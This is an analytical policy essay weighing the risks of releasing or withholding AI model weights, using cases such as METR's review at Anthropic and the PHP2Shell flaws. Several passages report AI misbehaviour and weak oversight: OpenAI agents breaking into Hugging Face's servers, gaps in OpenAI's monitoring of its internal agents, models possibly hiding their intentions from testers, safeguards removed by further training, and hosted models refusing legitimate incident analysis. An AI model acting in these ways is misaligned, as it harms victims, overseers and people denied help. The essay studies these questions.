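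Other studies usually do need the weights. Researchers who trace the internal computations behind an answer cannot see them through an ordinary hosted service. Retraining experiments, such as tests of how easily someone could remove a safeguard, change the weights. Repeating an experiment exactly requires the same version of the model, which a provider may have altered or retired.

Even then, the weights need not be public. A company can let researchers work on its own machines under supervision, or offer a service that trains a private copy on a customer's data. Casper and colleagues note that several of the studies that first showed how further training can undo safeguards used such services. But the company chooses which training methods the service allows, and it can reject a customer's data.

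Outside researchers need more than weights to answer some questions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted in an early guide to the debate that training data may help explain a model's outputs, and that rebuilding a model takes nearly all of its components and a record of how the developer made it. Few developers of open models publish that much.

| Question | What researchers need | Do public weights provide it? |
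|---|---|---|
| Does the model give dangerous or biased answers? | Queries | Yes |
| Can further training remove its safeguards? | Weights, or a training service | Yes |
| Which internal computations led to an answer? | Weights, or supervised access to them | Yes |
| Does an old experiment still give the same result? | The same version of the model | Yes |
| Where did a behaviour come from? | Training data and records | Only in part |
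| How do people misuse the model? | Usage records | No |
| Are a company's claims about its own research true? | Internal documents, data and interviews | No |

Open weights make it harder to scrutinize how people use a model and what harm results, because researchers lack usage records for downloaded copies.

### What researchers have learned from open models

DeepSeek's release of R1 let independent researchers do safety research on a model close to the frontier. But some of the most useful findings come from researchers who trained and shared their own models. O'Brien and colleagues filtered dangerous biology out of their model's training data. The filtering used less than 1% of the training compute, but it also removed many harmless documents. Comparing this with similar work, Casper and colleagues conclude that removing a whole field of science can leave a lasting gap in what a model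 knows. Removing toxic text, or material on a narrow scientific topic, works much less well. Casper and O'Brien both worked on the original filtering study, so they are not neutral judges of it, but they also report contrary results.

In one of those results, a version of filtering proved ineffective on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model. A safety finding from one open model can therefore fail to hold for another. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filtering matter, but find this hard to check because developers often don't disclose how much data they removed.

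Findings from open-weight models probably carry over best to closed frontier models when they concern a technique that all developers use. For example, researchers have shown that further training can undo safeguards, both on downloaded weights and through closed companies' training services. Findings are less likely to carry over when they depend on an ability that only the newest models have. If models learn to hide their intentions from testers at some level of skill, that will probably happen first inside a laboratory. Developers could measure how well findings carry over by repeating published experiments on their closed models and reporting which results held.

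### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Structured access can give outsiders evidence that they could not get from downloaded weights. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which matters for how soon AI might begin to improve itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two to three full-time employees working inside the company between 12 August and 29 October 2026, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR also saw scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, according to a METR passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

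METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

Readers can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason for the redactions, which was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to state its broadest conclusions, and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

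The hidden evidence included estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader who trusts METR's honesty can't judge whether it chose the right one. The published evidence is also uncertain. On Anthropic's version of a general capability index, the speed-up was 1.9 times, but other reasonable analyses of the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4.

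Anthropic justified the redactions by citing a countervailing risk: publishing the evidence might help other companies speed up too. It may also have wanted to keep its methods from competitors, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as necessary to get any assessment, but endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A legislature or regulator could read the whole report in confidence, which would improve oversight without giving the methods to competitors.

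The access also exposed information that Anthropic's public documents had obscured and that nobody could have discovered by downloading a model. In August the company said that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

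But METR depended on Anthropic's cooperation throughout. Midway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions. It took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, and it disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from the company.

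Companies have hidden much less in other assessments. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models for signs that AI agents might cause harm inside the companies. According to METR, the companies decided which non-public evidence it could publish but had no editorial control over the report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. When OpenAI checked METR's (2025) review of its gpt-oss testing before publication, METR made one material edit and left its conclusions unchanged. Reviewers can also disagree with a company publicly, as METR (2026) did in May when it found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

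These cases suggest that structured access works well when the important evidence is of little use to competitors. Evidence about accelerating research may be the most useful to them, so it is likely to be the most heavily redacted.

Structured access also admits very few people. Thousands of researchers can download an open model and try whatever they like, including ideas that no auditor has thought of. A company that picks its reviewers can also present their work as a reason not to disclose more. When a member of the US House of Representatives asked OpenAI for logs of several security incidents in July, the company cited documents including assessments by METR and Redwood Research. Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient because OpenAI had not released the logs.

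### Auditors and the people who talk to them

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have committed to hiring outside auditors and forming internal safety teams by 31 December 2026 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). These commitments carry out a voluntary accord that the companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may choose their auditors before the standards for judging those controls are settled.

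The terms of such audits determine whether they can replace open weights for some kinds of scrutiny. An auditor who sees only finished models will learn little about the risks of internal ones. If the company can redact whatever it likes, the public will have to rely on the auditor's judgement, as with METR's assessment. An auditor who needs the company's approval to keep the job has a reason to be lenient.

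Auditors also depend on employees, and a dispute at OpenAI in October showed how fragile that relationship can be. OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the Wall Street Journal first reported the allegation that they had shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. In an open letter on 8 October, the researchers denied mishandling sensitive information.

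OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Korbak gave a different account. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, the company brought in METR to investigate how they did it. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how this was done. Balesni had worked with other companies on ensuring that advanced models can still be monitored, and the letter said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its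 near-term corporate interests. The researchers feared that the company's statements about their dismissal would discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and which rule covered it. If OpenAI is right, it enforced the kind of confidentiality that persuades companies to let outsiders in, but if the researchers are right, it punished people for making outside scrutiny work. Either way, employees who don't know which conversations with an auditor might get them fired have a reason to say less. Researchers can study a downloaded model without an employee's help, but they can't learn from the model how a company supervises its own agents.

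That supervision can have serious gaps. Bot Mutiny describes a three-week exercise in which METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

### When wide access favours defenders

The claim about defenders is easiest to assess in software security, where attackers and defenders use a model for much the same task of finding flaws. Defenders have the advantage that they can examine a program before anyone uses it, and that each repair permanently removes a flaw attackers might have found. Attackers, however, may need only one flaw that defenders missed. A capable model speeds up both sides, so which side benefits more depends heavily on what happens after someone finds a flaw.

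Suppose that a fix becomes available on day 0 and that a fraction e^(−kt) of servers still lack it after t days. If attackers start to exploit the flaw on day a, the average server is exposed for

e^(−ka) / k days.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the average server takes 20 days to install the fix, so k is 0.05. If attackers need 30 days to work out an attack from the published fix, the average exposure is about 4.5 days. If an AI model lets them do it in one day, exposure rises to 19 days. If server owners then halve their average installation time to 10 days, exposure falls to about nine days, which is still twice the original figure. Giving every defender the same model as the attackers would not undo this increase unless it helped them test and install fixes faster.

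Wide access matters less when many organisations use the same software. One skilled team with a closed model can find a flaw in a popular program, and everyone who installs the fix benefits. Wide access matters more for programs that a company has written for itself, because no outside team is likely to search them. A small manufacturer with its own ordering system has to find the flaws itself or pay someone else to, and a scheme for vetted defenders, such as Project Glasswing, is unlikely to include a company like this.

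AISI's tests showed that the model is cheap to run, so a small organisation is more likely to lack staff who can tell a real flaw from a false alarm and fix the flaw without breaking something else. Open weights help defenders who are not allowed to send their code to another company, and those whose hosted model refuses legitimate security work. But criminals also benefit from a model that does not refuse.

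### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October 2026, closed models helped defenders find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. The flaws, together called PHP2Shell, could let a stranger run code on a server without logging in. According to *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call* (Tredger, 2026), researchers had worried about a theoretical weakness in 2024 but could not work out how to exploit it. Others later found a working method with OpenAI's models, and The Next Web reported that the audits also used Google's models. Researchers at the security company Wiz, who helped disclose the flaws, thought frontier models had made the decade-old bug much easier to exploit, according to *PHP Patches Fix Critical PHP2Shell RCE Vulnerabilities* (Cross, 2026).

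OpenAI says that AI found the flaws before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*), but details reportedly leaked before the planned disclosure. Security companies saw the first attempts to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before PHP released its fixes (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). Widespread activity began shortly after the fixes came out, and many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. If attackers in the example above start four days before the fix, the average exposure rises to 24 days.

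Two days after the emergency fixes, PHP warned of another flaw that could let attackers run code on servers with certain settings. It had no fix ready, according to The Hacker News' *PHP Warns of Another Unpatched RCE Risk* (2026).

The known damage was smaller than many people had feared. *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK, October 2026) reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no known mass exploitation as of 26 October. Many organisations took their websites offline, but Popular AI points out in *PHP2Shell* (2026) that these shutdowns were precautions and do not show that anyone had hacked the sites. By December, Irei was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the security industry had overreacted. A low number of victims could mean the danger was exaggerated or that the rush to install fixes worked. Comparing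 break-ins on servers that were patched early with those on servers patched late would help to separate these explanations.

The case weakens the claim that defenders need open weights to find serious flaws in widely used software, but it doesn't show that open models would have failed. Researchers could test this by giving the open models of September 2026 the unrepaired PHP code without hints. Downloaded copies of those models have not changed since, so they could not have learned about the flaws from later news. If an open model found the flaws, supporters of release could argue that many more defenders might have found them too, and advocates of withholding could argue the same about attackers.

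### Does biology favour attackers?

Amodei expects the balance to be much worse for defenders in biology. In Anthropic's July statement, he worried that capable models might let people quickly weaponise pandemic-level viruses using widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. His best-case example was Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop and supply COVID-19 vaccines. Regulators authorised the first of those vaccines within a year of the virus's discovery, but making and giving enough doses took much longer.

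Delay does more harm in a pandemic than in most software attacks because each infection can cause others. If infections doubled every week, they would grow about a thousandfold (2^10) during a ten-week delay, unless immunity or changes in behaviour slowed the spread. A published vaccine design also protects people only once they receive the vaccine, whereas a server's owner can download a software fix in minutes.

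Amodei wants rigorous testing before release to settle the question. Tests can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but that is only part of the question. The randomised trial with novices found no significant effect from mid-2025 models, so the next trial should use current models and include people with some training in biology. Participants could work with harmless organisms that require similar skills.

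His argument also assumes that attackers can get the materials. Authorised testers could check this by placing disguised orders with suppliers of synthetic DNA and recording how many the suppliers fill. If suppliers refused nearly all of them, a model's advice would help an attacker much less.

Testing the speed of defence would take a different exercise, in which health agencies and vaccine makers responded to a simulated outbreak, some with capable models and some without, and recorded how long each stage took. If AI shortened vaccine design from weeks to days but trials and manufacturing still took a year, Amodei would be largely right about the asymmetry between attack and defence, even if defenders had models as good as the attackers'. The asymmetry would be smaller than he fears if better detection, masks and ventilation could contain an outbreak before a vaccine was ready.

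Even if AI greatly helps biological defenders, the case for giving everyone the weights is weaker in biology than in software security. Almost every business has computer systems to protect, but relatively few organisations develop vaccines or track outbreaks, so a developer could vet most of them and give them access to a closed model.

It may also be easier to publish a model without dangerous biological knowledge than one without dangerous hacking skills. Casper and colleagues report promising results from filtering biology out of training data, but consider it an open question whether filtering can remove offensive hacking skills without also removing the defensive skills that overlap with them. Amodei sees recent research on modular training by Anthropic and AE Studio as a promising way to make open models safer. With either method, someone who has the weights and enough suitable data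 can still teach the model what its developer left out. Before the developer publishes the weights, testers can measure how much data, money and expertise that would take.

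## How net assessments count the risks of withholding

Testers can measure how easily someone could use a published model to cause harm, but nobody has a comparable test for the harm of keeping its weights private. The main methods for assessing open models don't require one. They include detailed instructions for estimating misuse, but treat dispersed power, competition and outside scrutiny separately, as benefits. Anyone who wants to follow Wiener's rule and choose the option that reduces overall risk the most has to work out how to combine the misuse estimates with these benefits.

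### Six steps for misuse and none for its absence

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for judging whether open models make a particular kind of misuse worse:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Establish how well society already defends against it.
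4. Look for evidence of marginal risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues tried the steps on two examples, one of which was sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000. But open image models let people without special skills make such images of a chosen person, sometimes on a phone, and new defences looked difficult. The researchers concluded that the marginal risk was considerable.

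In the other example, automated searching for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk low. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. Anyone repeating the assessment now would have to check both assumptions against models such as GLM-5.3.

The researchers also used the steps to examine seven earlier misuse studies and found six incomplete, including the cybersecurity analysis by Seger and colleagues. An incomplete study may still be right, but it can't show by itself that open models increase the risk.

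The same paper names five benefits of open models: they spread decisions about how models should behave, encourage innovation, speed up science, allow more transparency, and reduce monoculture and market concentration. Kapoor and colleagues discuss limits to these benefits but don't apply the six steps to them. They acknowledge that their procedure offers no way to weigh marginal benefits against marginal risk and leaves out the opportunity cost of not releasing a model.

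Assessors could fill much of this gap by applying the same steps to the harms of withholding. For a hospital that depends on a hosted model, the threat is that the service fails or the provider cuts off access. The existing risk is how often the hospital's other systems fail, and the existing defences include a second supplier. The marginal risk is the extra disruption the hospital faces by relying on the hosted model instead of running its own copy. The assessor would then ask whether the hospital could cheaply improve its defences, and record unknowns, such as how often hospitals' own servers would fail.

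### What other methods include

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) also has no procedure for the harms of withholding. It was written for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. The framework starts with the benefits of openness, including less concentrated markets. It then sets a risk threshold based on where people will deploy the model, who might misuse it, what it can do without safeguards, and how much harm society can absorb. A model below the threshold is in the green zone, and its developer may publish the weights. Yellow means staged or restricted release, and red means suspending release.

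Benefits affect a model's zone only when defenders use the weights to make society more resilient. The framework advises developers to weigh added risk against added benefit, but doesn't explain how.

Tse and colleagues leave out systemic risks because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes these risks worse than proprietary release does. That criterion is sensible for listing the dangers of release, but a net assessment also needs to include the dangers that release might reduce, and the criterion excludes all of them.

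The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) and the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) each had a section on market concentration and single points of failure. The 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, is narrower and has no such section, so an official who reads only this latest edition gets a fuller account of misuse than of concentration. The 2025 edition told policymakers to weigh marginal risks against marginal benefits, but added that there was no single correct answer.

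Advocates of openness have also made one-sided lists. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François et al., 2024) lists more than a dozen reasons for openness, including avoiding lock-in and letting more people look for faults. The framework is meant to describe openness and doesn't weigh these reasons against misuse.

One model does put both sides into the same sum. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, compares controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. The welfare from each policy is

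W = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I,

where b is the flow of benefits, H is the flow of harm, ρ is the rate at which the model discounts the future, and I is a one-time loss that does not fit into either flow. For open weights, I reflects the fact that nobody can recall them. For controlled access, it could include political capture or many users failing at once.

Commey chose illustrative values for the main calculation. The one-time loss was 0.38 for open weights with safeguards, 0.52 for open weights with minimal restrictions, and zero for controlled access. Despite having no one-time loss, controlled access ranked third of the four options. Early access for defenders ranked first, narrowly ahead of open weights with safeguards.

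### Small increases that add up

Marginal risk is the right measure for many decisions, but it can hide a growing danger because the baseline changes with every release. For example, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that when OpenAI tested its open model gpt-oss before release, the larger version scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot scored about the same, so publishing gpt-oss seemed to add little risk. But the best models on the test were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so an assessor who compared gpt-oss with a world without AI would have had more reason to worry.

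*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that AI developers do not consistently specify whether they use a pre-AI or a post-AI baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, October 2025) found that at least six of thirteen published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic and OpenAI argued that if a rival had already released a similar model with weaker safeguards, relaxing their own would add little to the total risk.

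The first *International AI Safety Report* warned that this reasoning could lead to a "boiling frog" scenario, in which many small increases add up to an unacceptable risk. Bengio and colleagues repeated the warning in 2026. Suppose a government allows any release that adds no more than one unit of risk. If developers publish ten such models a year, the total could rise by 20 units in two years even though every release met the standard. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging each open release against the last one a slippery slope, since nobody can withdraw the earlier models.

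The 2025 international report recommended setting a stable limit on tolerable risk before measuring marginal risk. Better defences could keep total risk below that limit even as models improve. But assessors would have to agree on a baseline to measure from, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that AI companies do not share one.

The appropriate measure also depends on who is deciding. A developer controls only its own release, so it needs to know how much risk that release would add. A regulator who can bind every developer should also consider the total risk across developers, from withholding as well as from release. One company's decision to keep its weights private hardly affects the concentration of power while others still publish, but if a dozen companies do the same, customers may have no good open model left.

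### A table with two sides

A net assessment should describe the harms of each option in the same terms. The table does this for the main harms and treats structured access separately from other forms of withholding.

| Option | Kind of harm | Who bears it | Baseline | Evidence | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Cyberattacks | Victims, including people who never used the model | Attacks possible with existing models and tools | Strong on models' skills, weak on the number of extra attacks | Owners can repair software, but nobody can recall the weights |
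| Release | Biological attacks | The public | What attackers could do without this model | One trial found no significant effect from mid-2025 models | Deaths are permanent, and so is the release |
| Release | Faults left in old copies | Users and the people they serve | A host that repairs the model for everyone | Counts of modified models, but not of the resulting harm | Each owner can update |
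| Withholding | Outages, cut-offs and lock-in | Customers and the people they serve | Customers running their own copies | Documented incidents, but no comparison with self-hosting | Service usually returns, but leaving gets harder |
| Withholding | Correlated failure | Users and the people they serve | The models and hosts people would otherwise use | Experiments and public test results | A host can repair the fault but not the damage |
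| Withholding | Weaker defence and scrutiny | Defenders and researchers without access, and the public | What they can do with existing open models | Individual cases | The developer can publish later, but some damage may be done |
| Withholding | Concentrated power | Customers and citizens | The balance of power if the developer published | Market shares for economic power, scenarios for coercive power | Often slow, and perhaps impossible after a coup |
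| Structured access | Exclusion of some defenders | Organisations outside the programme | The access they would have after release | Little systematic evidence | The developer can admit more users |
| Structured access | Misuse or leaks by approved users | Victims of attacks | Complete secrecy | Little systematic evidence | The developer can remove users but not recall leaked weights |

Some other harms of withholding remain under structured access, because the developer still controls the model. An assessment that considers only attackers and selected defenders can miss these harms. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses a game-theoretic model to compare public release with giving a new AI model to a defender first, which leaves the attacker one generation behind. Early access for the defender was the best choice in 80% to 95% of simulations, depending on the model. Those percentages describe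 the gain to the defender, so an assessment needs to count the effects on a small company outside the early-access programme separately.

The baseline can change how serious an incident looks. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, its staff tried to use commercial hosted models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The models refused because the records contained real attack code, so the staff finished the work with their own copy of the open-weight GLM-5.2. Commey warns that this was not a controlled comparison, and that nobody knows how often hosted models refuse such work. The refusals delayed the investigation but didn't stop it, because an open model was available. If no developer had published a capable model, the same refusals might have done much more damage.

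### Mistakes in adding up the harms

People can easily apply a strict baseline to the harms they doubt and a loose one to the harms they fear. Suppose criminals use a released model for 100 attacks but would have carried out 90 of them without it, and customers of a withheld model suffer 30 outages but would have had 20 on their own servers. The marginal harms are 10 attacks and 10 outages. An opponent of release who compares 100 attacks with 10 outages counts gross harm on one side and marginal harm on the other, as does a supporter who compares 10 attacks with 30 outages. Kapoor and colleagues similarly warn against assuming that closed models are intrinsically safer, because their safeguards can fail too.

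Another common mistake is counting the same effect twice. "Release increases competition" and "withholding reduces competition" describe a single difference between two options. If that difference is worth five units, an assessor who lists it as both a benefit of release and a risk of withholding will count ten. Attacks that release causes and withholding prevents can be counted twice in the same way. The simplest remedy is to choose one option as the reference point and record only how the other differs from it. Commey also guards against double counting by including competition and reliable service in the flow of benefits, and reserving the one-time loss for lasting harms that the flows leave out.

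Other developers' releases are also easy to forget. An American company can't keep an ability out of circulation by withholding its own weights if Chinese companies publish comparable models. In Commey's model, the chance that a group still has no adequate substitute t years after a developer withholds a model is

e^(−λt),

where a higher λ means that the group finds substitutes faster. With the paper's illustrative rates, 39% of sophisticated attackers and 50% of defenders would still lack a substitute after a year. If the model is equally useful to both groups, release would by then add more to the defenders' abilities than to these attackers'. But casual criminals, who would hardly look for a substitute, would gain almost the full benefit of the release.

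A rival's release also reduces the harm of withholding, because customers who depend on the withheld model can switch to the rival's. An assessor who ignores rivals will therefore tend to overstate the harms on both sides. Treating a rival's release as certain is equally wrong. Williams and colleagues point out that companies struggle to assess even their own models and often lack the information to judge a competitor's abilities and safeguards. A company that overrates its rival will underestimate the risk of its own release.

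Finally, assessors often leave out harms that nobody has measured. In a numerical total, this has the same effect as estimating them at zero.

### How long must the lag be?

A simple example shows how these considerations fit together. The units of harm are arbitrary and the numbers are invented, so the example can show which facts matter but not what any real developer should do.

Suppose that releasing a model adds 3 units of misuse a month until a rival publishes an equally capable open model. After that, attackers would have had such a model anyway. Withholding adds 2 units a month over the same period, through outages and weaker defence, plus a fixed 8 units from dependence that persists after the rival's release. If the rival takes L months, the harms are equal when

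3L = 2L + 8,

so the break-even lag is eight months. If the rival takes four months, release causes 12 units of harm and withholding causes 16. If the rival takes a year, release causes 36 and withholding causes 32. Release is therefore less harmful when the lag is shorter than eight months, and withholding is less harmful when it is longer. An assessor who forgot the rival and counted two years of harm would get 72 units for release and 56 for withholding, and would recommend withholding however soon the rival was due.

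More generally, if release adds m units a month and withholding adds w units a month plus a fixed amount F, the break-even lag is F / (m − w). The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Break-even lag |
|---|---|
| Release adds 4 units a month instead of 3 | 4 months |
| Release adds 2.5 units a month | 16 months |
| Withholding adds 1 unit a month instead of 2 | 4 months |
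| Withholding adds 2.5 units a month | 16 months |
| Lasting dependence costs 4 units instead of 8 | 4 months |
| Lasting dependence costs 16 units | 16 months |
| Release also causes 5 units of lasting harm | 3 months |

The break-even lag is sensitive to the monthly rates because it depends on the gap between them. Raising the misuse rate by a third, from 3 to 4, halves the lag. If release adds no more harm each month than withholding does, there is no break-even lag, and release is less harmful however long the rival takes. If withholding has the lower monthly rate and causes no lasting dependence, it is less harmful at any lag.

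The comparison also depends on when dependence becomes entrenched. The example counts all 8 units of harm from dependence even if the rival appears after a week. Suppose instead that this harm builds up by 1 unit a month and stops at 8. Withholding then causes 3 units of harm a month for the first eight months, the same as release, and less than release after that. The case for early release disappears, although the eventual harm from dependence is the same. Research on how quickly customers become locked in would therefore be useful.

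Nobody knows the lag in advance. If it is equally likely to be two or 16 months, the average is nine, and withholding does slightly less harm on average, 26 units against 27 for release. The assessor can use the average lag only because each month adds the same amount of harm. If the danger grew with time, for example because criminals gradually built the model into their operations, the assessor would have to calculate the harm for each possible lag separately.

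Structured access might cause less harm than either release or withholding. Suppose vetted access causes 1 unit of misuse and 1 of dependence a month, plus 3 units of lasting dependence. It would then always cause 5 units less harm than withholding the model from everyone, and less harm than release if the rival takes more than three months. Comparing only release and full withholding would therefore leave out the best option for most lags.

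The eight-month figure came from invented rates, so it doesn't support publishing, even though open models currently trail closed ones in hacking by less than that, about four to seven months. To use this method for a real model, an assessor would first have to estimate the extra misuse, the extra disruption and the lasting dependence.

### Harms that nobody can measure

Concentrated power is probably the hardest harm to include. Economists can measure market shares, but nobody can count the abuses of power that a decision prevented. Williams and colleagues point out that the absolute risk of a catastrophe from AI is also difficult to quantify, because catastrophes are rare, depend on context and leave little evidence. An assessor who estimates the risk of a pandemic by judgement therefore has no good reason to exclude the risk of a coup for being speculative. Casper and colleagues similarly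 urge openness to evidence that some models may pose large risks if deployed in certain ways and that others may concentrate power if they stay closed.

One approach is to use a range instead of a single figure. Commey's main calculation set the one-time loss from controlled access to zero, but Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions in which this loss varied between 0 and 0.65. Controlled access was the best policy in 25.8% of the combinations where the loss was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 12.7% of those where it was in the highest quarter.

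These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges. Controlled access won in 18.3% of all the combinations, but in 7.7% with narrower ranges for every assumption and 32.3% with wider ones. An assessor could get almost any answer by choosing convenient ranges, so each range needs a reason. Better data would also help, since Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long attackers and defenders each take to find a substitute, and how much harm comes from people who would misuse a model only if it were public.

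Sometimes the assessor needs to know only whether a harm is large enough to change the decision. In the break-even example with a lag of 12 months, release causes 36 units of harm and withholding causes 24 before counting lasting dependence. Release is the less harmful choice only if that dependence adds more than 12 units. People who can't agree on an exact figure may still agree on whether it exceeds 12. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) takes a related approach to replacing an existing process with AI. It assesses the difference in risk between the two systems when nobody can establish the right answers for judging either one.

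Scenarios are useful when several uncertain events depend on one another. Bengio and colleagues used scenarios and forecasts to describe how AI might develop by 2030. An assessor could also use scenarios to examine how publishing a particular model might affect the concentration of power. If Chinese companies keep publishing strong models, releasing this one might hardly affect the balance of power. If they stop but several closed developers compete, the release might give customers their only open alternative. If one laboratory pulls far ahead, the release might do little to restrain it.

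A panel could then estimate how likely each future is and how much difference release would make. It could use the Delphi method, listed in the first *International AI Safety Report*, and answer a series of questionnaires to work towards a consensus. The panel would need people who understand coups and competition law as well as AI. Even then, it might give a vivid scenario more weight than it deserves, and a consensus might reflect assumptions that all the experts share.

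Governments may reasonably differ on how much extra misuse to accept to make an abuse of power less likely. This is a question of values that none of these methods can settle. Tse and colleagues recommend setting thresholds by "holistic judgment", which at least avoids giving false precision to guesses. But outsiders can't challenge such a judgement unless they know what went into it, so the assessor should record the range chosen for each harm, the reasons for that range and the weight given to the harm.

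Commey proposes a release memorandum that would state the period under consideration, list the groups affected, and estimate each group's chance of getting a comparable model with and without release. It would also give evidence of how readily each group would use the model to cause harm or protect against it, and name events that should reopen the decision, such as new foreign weights or a large fall in the cost of running models. For the risk of concentrated power, those events could include a drop in the number of independent developers.

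The memorandum should also keep the developer's profits separate from the harms and benefits to everyone else. A company that earns money by restricting access may withhold more than is good for society, because it doesn't bear the losses of the defenders it shuts out. One that profits when others build on its open model may release too much, because most of the harm from misuse falls on other people.

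## Is withholding a safe default? Irreversibility and the burden of proof

Developers often have to decide whether to release a model's weights before anyone has finished a net assessment, or after an inconclusive one. Many people would keep the weights private in these cases, because a developer can publish them later but cannot recall them once they are published. Even Brooks, who wants openness by default, conceded this asymmetry in AI Frontiers. It is the best argument for calling withholding the safe default, meaning the less risky choice when evidence is lacking.

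### The value of keeping a choice open

The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked out how uncertainty should affect irreversible decisions. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, summarises their example of a virgin redwood forest that the authorities can preserve or allow to be clear-cut. If they preserve it this year, they can still log it next year, but if they log it now, the old forest is gone. When they don't know what the forest is worth, it makes sense to give up some profit to find out first.

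Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Fisher later gave three conditions for it, which Sunstein quotes. Decision-makers must be uncertain about future costs and benefits, they must expect to learn more over time, and at least one option must be irreversible.

A developer with an untested model may meet all three conditions. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model will be useful for two periods. Publishing it avoids 10 units of harm in each period, for example by helping defenders. But there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing it causes 100 units of harm. Waiting one period reveals whether it is dangerous. Publishing at once yields, on average,

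10 + 10 − 0.2 × 100 = 0.

A developer that waits loses the benefit of the first period, then publishes only if the model turns out to be safe. That yields

0.8 × 10 = 8.

Withholding the model forever yields 0, so the example supports waiting for an answer but not permanent secrecy. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, likewise finds that waiting is better than committing to preserve a forest forever, provided that new information might favour development.

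An analyst who overlooked the developer's chance to learn would see no difference between publishing at once and never publishing. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe the correction as a shadow tax on the irreversible action, an imaginary charge that leads the analyst to the right decision. In this example, the tax is 8 units.

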